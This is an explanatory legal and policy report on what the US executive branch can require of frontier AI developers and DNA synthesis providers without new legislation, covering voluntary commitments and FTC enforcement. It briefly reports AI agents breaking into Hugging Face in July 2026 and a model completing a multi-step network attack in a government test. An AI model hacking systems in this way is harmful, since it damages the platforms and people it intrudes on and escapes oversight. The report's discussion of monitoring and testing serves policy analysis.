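# What the US Executive Branch Can Require of AI Developers and DNA Synthesis Providers Without New Legislation

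## How a president can and cannot bind a private company

The US executive branch, which consists of the president and the departments and agencies under him, carries out the laws that Congress passes. It has no general power to tell private companies what to do. Any order that a company must obey has to be based on a statute, the Constitution or an agreement that the company signed. This rule has become pressing in the 2020s because of two industries, one that trains the most capable AI models and one that makes DNA to order. Presidents who did not want to wait for Congress have used statutes that earlier Congresses wrote with arms production, exports, foreign threats and false advertising in mind.

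### The two industries

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models by running very large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to copy. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and look for security flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a British government test in which Anthropic's model Mythos completed, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours.

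A DNA synthesis provider makes DNA to order. A customer, usually a laboratory, sends in a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers order DNA this way for vaccines, enzymes and diagnostic tests. Before filling an order, the provider can check whether the string contains a sequence of concern (a stretch linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) and whether the customer is legitimate. These two checks are called synthesis screening.

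This report covers AI developers and DNA synthesis providers together because both could help someone build a pathogen. An AI model may help a person design one or guide them through the laboratory steps of making it. To turn a design into an organism, that person will often have to buy DNA. The order is a physical step in a process otherwise done with software, and the provider can screen it. But a provider may choose not to screen, and a customer with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA in their own laboratory.

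President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered both industries. According to the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers, including safety test results. It also directed the White House science office to write a framework to encourage DNA companies to screen their customers. That framework came out in April 2024, and the order required recipients of federal research money to follow it.

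### What an executive order does

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, though neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a report for Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on delegated authority, meaning power that Congress has given the president or an agency by statute. The president's constitutional powers are broadest in military and foreign affairs. For example, President Truman could act as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

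Executive Order 14110 gave instructions to the Commerce Department, not to AI companies. The department could question companies because the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense. The president always acts through an agency, which uses a statute to issue a rule, subpoena or licence requirement that the company must obey. The agency can instead write a term into a contract or grant, and the company takes on the duty by accepting the money. An order that only tells officials to "encourage" or "work with" an industry places no new obligation on that industry.

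Orders are also easy to undo. Any president can revoke a predecessor's, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in 2025.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on new contracts. Mediation and a referral to a federal wage board both failed, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly every weapon they used contained steel. Hours before the deadline, President Truman signed an order directing the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer then ordered the companies' presidents to continue managing the mills for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued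 him. The Supreme Court ruled for them on 2 June, 55 days after Truman signed the order.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them, and it called the procedure in one of them, the DPA, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also voted down a proposal in 1947 to let the government seize plants in labor disputes. Black found no authority in the Constitution either. He reasoned that a commander in chief's authority over a theater of war does not extend to factories at home, and that a president's duty to execute the laws does not include making them, whereas Truman's order directed that "a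 presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President".

Courts today rely less on Black's opinion in *Youngstown* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence. Jackson thought that how much power a president has depends on what Congress has done, and he distinguished three situations.

In the first category, the president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then greatest, because he has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. Richards's example is Trump's April 2020 order, which used the DPA to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic.

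In the second, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where Congress's silence may in practice invite a president to act and the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. A president's claim to a power is stronger if Congress has long accepted its use. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land without a specific statute, partly because Congress had tolerated at least 252 similar orders.

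In the third, the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. He can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject, and he will usually lose in court.

Jackson then applied these three situations to the steel seizure. The first did not apply, because the government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. Nor did the second, because Congress had already provided three lawful procedures for such a crisis, and Truman had used none of them. One was the Taft-Hartley Act, which Congress had passed over his veto. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that he could have used the act to order the strikers back to work for eighty days. The seizure therefore fell into the third situation and could be upheld only if Congress had no power to control the seizure of strike-bound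 industries. Six of the nine justices voted against Truman.

Jackson admitted that his grouping was over-simplified, and in 1981 the Supreme Court described a spectrum rather than three categories. The grouping still helps predict how a court would view a president's order. A president who ordered every AI developer to hand over its models before release, without citing a statute, would be in the twilight zone at best. If Congress had already legislated on model testing and chosen a gentler method, the president's authority would be at its weakest, as Truman's was.

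### Three limits on stretching a statute

Because few domestic orders rest on the Constitution alone, disputes usually concern the first of Jackson's situations. The government cites a statute, and the company argues that the statute does not authorize the order. Three bodies of law help determine who is right.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The standard example is the Supreme Court's decision in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). In 2015 the agency set carbon limits for existing power plants under a provision of the Clean Air Act that it had used only a handful of times since 1970. Its earlier limits had assumed that each plant would run more cleanly. The new limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without shifting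 production to gas, wind or solar, and the agency projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The agency relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" for its authority. Six justices held that the word "system" was too vague to authorize restructuring the power industry, particularly when Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a similar program.

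A lawyer for an AI company would look for the same warning signs: the provision is old, seldom used and loosely worded, and the government is suddenly using it to control a whole industry. A licensing scheme for frontier models under a Cold War statute would show all of these signs, while a questionnaire sent to a dozen companies would show few.

The reach of the major questions doctrine is not fully settled. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not let a president impose tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, and those three wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, so a company with a good textual argument may not need the doctrine.

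A second limit is that judges now decide for themselves the best reading of an unclear statute. Under the Chevron rule, which courts followed from 1984, if a statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, a judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency in charge, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An agency's view can still persuade judges, especially on technical facts within its expertise. But agencies have lost a large advantage in fitting AI models or synthetic DNA into definitions written decades ago.

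*Loper Bright* still allows statutes to grant discretion explicitly. A court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. *The White House*, a survey of presidential powers over AI from the think tank Center for American Progress, points out that the law on government purchasing lets the president set "policies and directives that the President considers necessary" to carry it out. The statute's purpose, economy and efficiency in procurement, limits that discretion.

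The third limit is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies act and how courts review them. An agency making a binding rule must follow set procedures, which normally include publishing a proposal and taking comments. A company can then ask a court to set the rule aside because the agency skipped a step, gave no adequate reasons or went beyond its statute. The court gives the agency some latitude on reasons and facts but, after *Loper Bright*, none on the law. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the act. As Richards explains, this protects him little in practice, because a challenger can sue the officials who carry out the order, as the steel companies did when they sued Sawyer rather than Truman.

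Courts can enforce these three limits only if someone sues. Republican officials and some industry lobbyists had questioned the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110, but nobody had challenged them in court when the Institute for Law & AI wrote in 2024. A president can use a legally doubtful power for years if companies would rather comply than sue.

### Four ways to get a company to act

The government needs no statute to ask a company for something, and a company that declines breaks no law. Developers' testing arrangements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, rest on such requests. Ball and Frazier wrote in May 2026 that the leading developers already gave CAISI access voluntarily. They thought developers might also accept a fixed testing window of two or three weeks before each release out of self-interest,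 since no company wants to be blamed for a cyberattack it could have foreseen through testing, and cooperation may help developers avoid compulsory review. Statutes play only a minor role in these voluntary arrangements. For example, section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they act together under an agreement that the president has approved.

The executive branch can also attach conditions to contracts and grants. Its authority over contracts comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act (the Procurement Act). Its authority over grants comes from the statute behind each grant program and from the White House budget office's power to issue guidance on how agencies award funds. The Institute for Law & AI considered contract conditions on AI safety likely to survive in court, because courts have required only a "reasonably close nexus"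 between the condition and efficient purchasing. That seems somewhat optimistic. The Center for American Progress notes that challengers won injunctions against two of President Biden's contractor rules, a vaccine-or-test mandate and a $15 minimum wage, although it argues that the courts' reasons would not apply to its own AI proposals. Conditions on grants are even harder for a president to impose alone, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

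A funding condition binds only those who accept the money. This limit matters less for DNA synthesis, because many buyers are researchers with federal grants. The 2024 framework required those researchers to buy only from providers that follow its screening rules, which put pressure on providers through their customers. It would have little effect on a provider that sells only to private firms.

The mildest way the government can compel a company is to require information from it. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president do this for national defense. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, require companies to answer questions for an industry study even when it suspects no wrongdoing. The company must answer truthfully but does not have to change how it operates.

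Prohibition is the strongest of the four, and it includes licence requirements, which forbid an activity until an agency permits it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department forbid unlicensed exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. IEEPA lets a president, in a declared emergency, block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it company by company. The first two mostly depend on a foreign element, while the third developed around harm to consumers. A ban is therefore hardest to impose on an American company that releases a model to American users and describes it honestly.

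### An early survey, and what has happened since

The Institute for Law & AI examined whether a president could use these powers to build, without Congress, a federal system for tracking and licensing AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer was no, but its memorandum ranked eleven groups of authorities by how useful they were likely to be, with the DPA first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, funding conditions and the FTC. It deliberately included some authorities that were unlikely to work. One was section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president in an emergency close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves. The section might conceivably cover a data center, but no president has ever used it.

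The institute estimated how likely the government was to use each power but did not predict how a lawsuit would end, because too much would depend on the details. The memorandum therefore remains a good guide to the statutes, but its account of how the government uses them is out of date. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed its main example of the DPA being applied to AI. The February 2026 tariff ruling narrowed IEEPA but left in place the powers to investigate, block and prohibit foreign dealings. In May 2026, while the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier examined the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act and found no clear authority in any of them to make such a review compulsory. Their reading was preliminary, and they favored the voluntary alternative. An executive order on reviewing models before release followed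 in June 2026, and on 5 November the White House issued NSTM-6, its national policy on screening DNA orders.

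## What AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

Since 2023 the White House has relied heavily on the mildest of these methods, asking developers for voluntary commitments. These are public promises that no statute or contract requires a company to keep. President Biden collected the first set, and President Trump has continued the practice. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order as a continuation of Biden's approach, now centered on cybersecurity and national security.

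### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed on that September. Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

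The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. Their remaining promises were to publish reports on each model, study harms to society, work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and protect model weights.

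The commitment on weights is the most relevant to national security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its terms. A company had to limit access to the weights to employees whose job required it, run an insider-threat program "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and store and use the weights "in an appropriately secure environment". These terms covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so they stopped applying once a developer published a model's weights.

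The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so it could also cover new models from companies well behind the leaders. The promises in both versions were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

### Seoul and the testing agreements

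The next round of commitments came on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

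Four major developers had made an earlier promise, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British technology department, when asked whether voluntary promises were enough, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

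US government testers get access to models through agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI has also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

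### The accord of September 2026

In July 2026 a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Concern about such incidents helped produce the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI and has no separate technical meaning here. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists four layers of controls that each company agreed to set up:

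- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check from outside;
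- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone acts on them.

The four layers do not include protecting model weights from theft, which was a specific promise in 2023. They also include no duty to stop training or withhold a model that fails an audit. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier sets of commitments but not this one, although it calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt the controls.

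The companies that signed the accord are mainly responsible for overseeing it. They choose their own auditors, and they are to meet regularly and write the standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal mechanism for enforcing it.

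The nearest thing to a federal overseer is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and two other officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's task as coordinating federal policy and reporting on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. The force is also considering whether existing liability laws can apply to AI companies, but neither task amounts to auditing the signatories.

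On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions for the task force. They include coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI, but not checking compliance with the accord.

The companies had not published their joint standards when Arnold & Porter wrote on 2 November. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, and Crowell & Moring think the accord's regular meetings to draft the standards may raise similar concerns.

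### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments from 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

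Companies satisfied an average of 53% of the questions. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
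| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

The top figure is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and so automatically received full marks for labeling. Without those points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%.

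Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Its detailed tables give Palantir full marks and ten companies zero, for an average of 22.9%. Its abstract lists Palantir among eleven companies at zero, for an average of 17%. The results section combines the two versions, reporting the 22.9% average alongside eleven zeros and no perfect score. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's disputed points, but removing them would lower it by less than one percentage point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three requirements for protecting weights, and Amazon and Google each met one.

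A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the ten or eleven companies with that score left their weights unprotected. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to guard. Still, at least one company met each of the three requirements in public, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

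An earlier check had a similar result. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, labeling and safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reports.

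### Why the promises are hard to hold anyone to

Much of the trouble comes from vague wording. The White House never defined an "appropriately secure environment" for weights or said how much red-teaming was enough. One commitment simply included "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta that point for working with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments are loose enough that four researchers with a written rubric had to argue over a quarter of their scores, and a company can easily choose the reading that suits it.

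The government also set up no way to check compliance, so companies have judged their own. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, though the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited a program that pays outsiders to find bugs, but did not say that it covered its AI systems. The 2026 accord improves on this by requiring an outside auditor, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended precise terms suited to each type of company and a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

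A company that breaks its promise faces no set penalty. Companies can also get the terms weakened before they take effect. A draft of the June 2026 order set a 90-day access period, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the White House cut it to 30 days after industry objected.

Competition makes these promises harder to keep. Strong security takes money and time, and pausing development takes more of both. A developer that keeps an expensive promise may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. Each developer might accept the expense and delay if its competitors had to do the same, but voluntary promises can't guarantee that.

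### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's experience shows how these pressures affect a company that took its promise seriously. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter protections, called an AI Safety Level, if a model crossed a capability threshold such as being able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

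Version 3.0 of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

Anthropic's thresholds for applying stricter protections proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter protections in doubtful cases, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same.

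Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, it found that policymakers were prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little support at the federal level.

The last reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report on securing model weights from the research organization RAND. The report's top standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND judged that meeting it was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its upper levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

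The third reason is the most persuasive, because a company that promises to wait for a level of security it cannot reach alone may have to wait indefinitely while its rivals continue. This problem also limits what the government could achieve by enforcing the promise. According to RAND, part of what companies lack is expertise that the executive branch holds and would have to share. Uncertainty about a threshold, by contrast, does not by itself justify abandoning a pause, since a cautious company could treat a doubtful case as a crossing, as Anthropic says it did.

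In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and will report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review those reports in some circumstances, but the models Anthropic had in February did not require outside review. Anthropic updated the policy again in May 2026.

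Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But no outsider could enforce the pledge, and Anthropic could remove it by publishing a new version.

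### What the promises achieved

Voluntary commitments have advantages, most obviously speed. The Biden White House had commitments from the first seven companies three months before it issued Executive Order 14110. When Trump revoked that order in 2025, the companies' promises remained in place. The Seoul commitments also reached developers in China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, where an American president would have little power to give orders.

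Promises are also more flexible than rules. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different methods, use the same ones in several countries, and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. That is useful while nobody knows which methods work. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material, and it put the full set of protections for that level into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but thezvi, who disliked the new version, also credits the old one with leading those two companies to write frameworks.

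The government's clearest gain is in testing capacity. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic met the requirement to share non-public information with the government, and both did so through their 2024 testing agreements. The agreements of May 2026 raised the number of developers that had agreed to such testing to five.

It is harder to show that the promises changed what companies did, because the companies most willing to sign may be those that needed to change least. In Wang and colleagues' study, the July 2023 signatories scored an average of 69%, against 45% for the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better.

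Some voluntary practices have since become law. Anthropic points to statutes in California and New York that require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and says that policies like its own helped shape early AI rules. DNA synthesis providers also wrote their own screening code. Arnold & Porter expects the 2026 accord to spread similarly, through contracts, government purchasing terms and courts' views of what counts as reasonable care. The firm also warns of a more immediate risk, that a signatory that breaks its public commitments could face a claim of deceptive practices from regulators such as the FTC or, if it is publicly traded, an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors.

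## Holding companies to their public promises through the FTC

Arnold & Porter's warning about deception is based on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Section 5 does not require companies to promise anything, but it lets the FTC act against a company that makes a false claim about its product. Since the late 1990s the FTC has brought such cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies, and the same reasoning applies to an AI developer's claims about security and testing.

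### A false claim about model weights

Suppose a developer tells business customers on its website that it protects its model weights to Security Level 3, a RAND standard meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. In fact, hundreds of employees can copy the weights to their own laptops, though nobody has stolen them yet.

The FTC would probably start with deception. As the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance explains in *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The developer's claim is specific and false, and corporate buyers cannot practically check it. The FTC would not have to prove that the developer meant to lie or that any particular customer believed the claim.

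The main dispute would be over materiality. The developer could argue that its customers pay for access to a model and lose nothing if a thief copies the weights. The FTC would reply that it presumes express claims to be material, because companies rarely advertise things they expect buyers to ignore. Buyers may also treat the security of the weights as a sign of how well the developer protects their own data. The FTC has the better argument, at least for a claim on a sales page. Its argument would be weaker for the same claim in a letter to a White House official, which few customers would read.

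The FTC can bring an unfairness case even if a company has made no promise. Congress defined unfairness in a 1994 amendment to the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Members of the public cannot protect themselves against a stolen model, and weak security has few benefits beyond lower costs. But the FTC would struggle to show the injury, because someone would first have to steal the weights and then use them for fraud or something worse, possibly against people who had never dealt with the developer. A prediction that this will happen is weaker evidence than the false statement on a company's website that the FTC could cite in a deception case.

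### From a demand for documents to a fine

The FTC usually investigates with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony under oath. The company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it.

The commissioners then vote on whether to issue a complaint. They need "reason to believe" that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest. They can bring the case before the agency's administrative law judge. The company can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The commissioners can also ask a federal district court for an injunction.

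Most companies settle by accepting a consent order. The company usually admits nothing but agrees to stop making the false claim. In privacy and security cases, it often also agrees to run a compliance program for 20 years, with outside assessments every two years. In the example, the order could require the developer to adopt specific controls from RAND's standard. The order would bind the developer for 20 years, whereas it could have deleted its original promise from its website at any time.

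A company risks a fine only once the order is in place. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to comply counted as a separate violation.

Google went through the whole process within about two and a half years. In February 2010 it launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail. At the time, its privacy policy promised to ask for consent before using people's information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google had used Gmail data for Buzz without asking. Google settled in 2011, accepting 20 years of privacy assessments but paying no money. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million over an alleged violation of the settlement order. According to the FTC, Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their computers, and then placed them.

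The FTC's order against Facebook became final in 2012, after the agency alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to personally certify compliance. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it too lenient. The 2026 White House accord also calls for an independent board committee, but no order requires signatories to create one.

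### Why the FTC may not be able to act

Section 5 itself carries no fine for a first violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the FTC cannot recover consumers' money through the provision it uses to seek injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, mainly when a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent.

Most of the FTC's largest recent awards rest on narrower laws. A footnote in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lists $2.5 billion from Amazon, $550 million from Epic Games and $425 million from Equifax. The FTC won these sums under laws or rules on online subscriptions, children's privacy and financial data. No similar federal consumer law covers model weights, but a developer that lies to obtain federal money may be liable under the False Claims Act.

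The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's use of Section 5 against poor cybersecurity, arguing that Congress had never given the agency power over data security. According to the FTC, hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment information from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that poor security can be an unfair practice and that Wyndham had fair notice of this. Wyndham settled a few months later without paying anything. The FTC could point to identifiable customers and measurable losses in this case, which it might not have after a theft of model weights.

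The FTC did worse against LabMD, a medical testing company. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with information on about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the order in 2018 because it required the company to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security had been unfair, but they objected that no court could tell whether the company had obeyed such an order.

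This ruling matters for AI developers because many of their promises are vague. An order to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment", the phrase in the 2023 White House commitments, would probably fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD. An order listing access controls from a named standard would be much more likely to be upheld. Vagueness also weakens the original deception case, since courts do not expect reasonable buyers to rely on general boasts such as "we take safety seriously".

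Section 5 gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer that has published no security standard cannot break one, and one that admits its weights are poorly protected has not deceived anyone about them. The FTC accepted a similar limit on its authority in its 2026 draft policy on personalized pricing, where retailers set prices using data about each customer. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance reports that the agency conceded it could not ban the practice outright and encouraged retailers to disclose it.

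Companies can also withdraw promises, though the FTC has restricted this in privacy cases. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, for applying a weaker privacy policy to information that customers had provided under the old one. An equivalent is harder to find for model weights, so a developer could probably lower its security standard at any time if it said so openly. The California and New York laws on publishing risk plans make it harder for developers to say nothing at all. If a developer misstates its practices in such a plan, the FTC could try to use the statement against it.

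### AI cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC, chaired by Biden appointee Lina Khan, announced five cases over AI products. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

Another FTC case was against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The FTC's main complaint was that Rytr gave customers the means to deceive others. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, dissented. As Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that punishing a developer because customers might misuse a general tool stretched the FTC's authority. Trump made him chairman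 in January 2025, and the FTC canceled the Rytr order by the end of that year.

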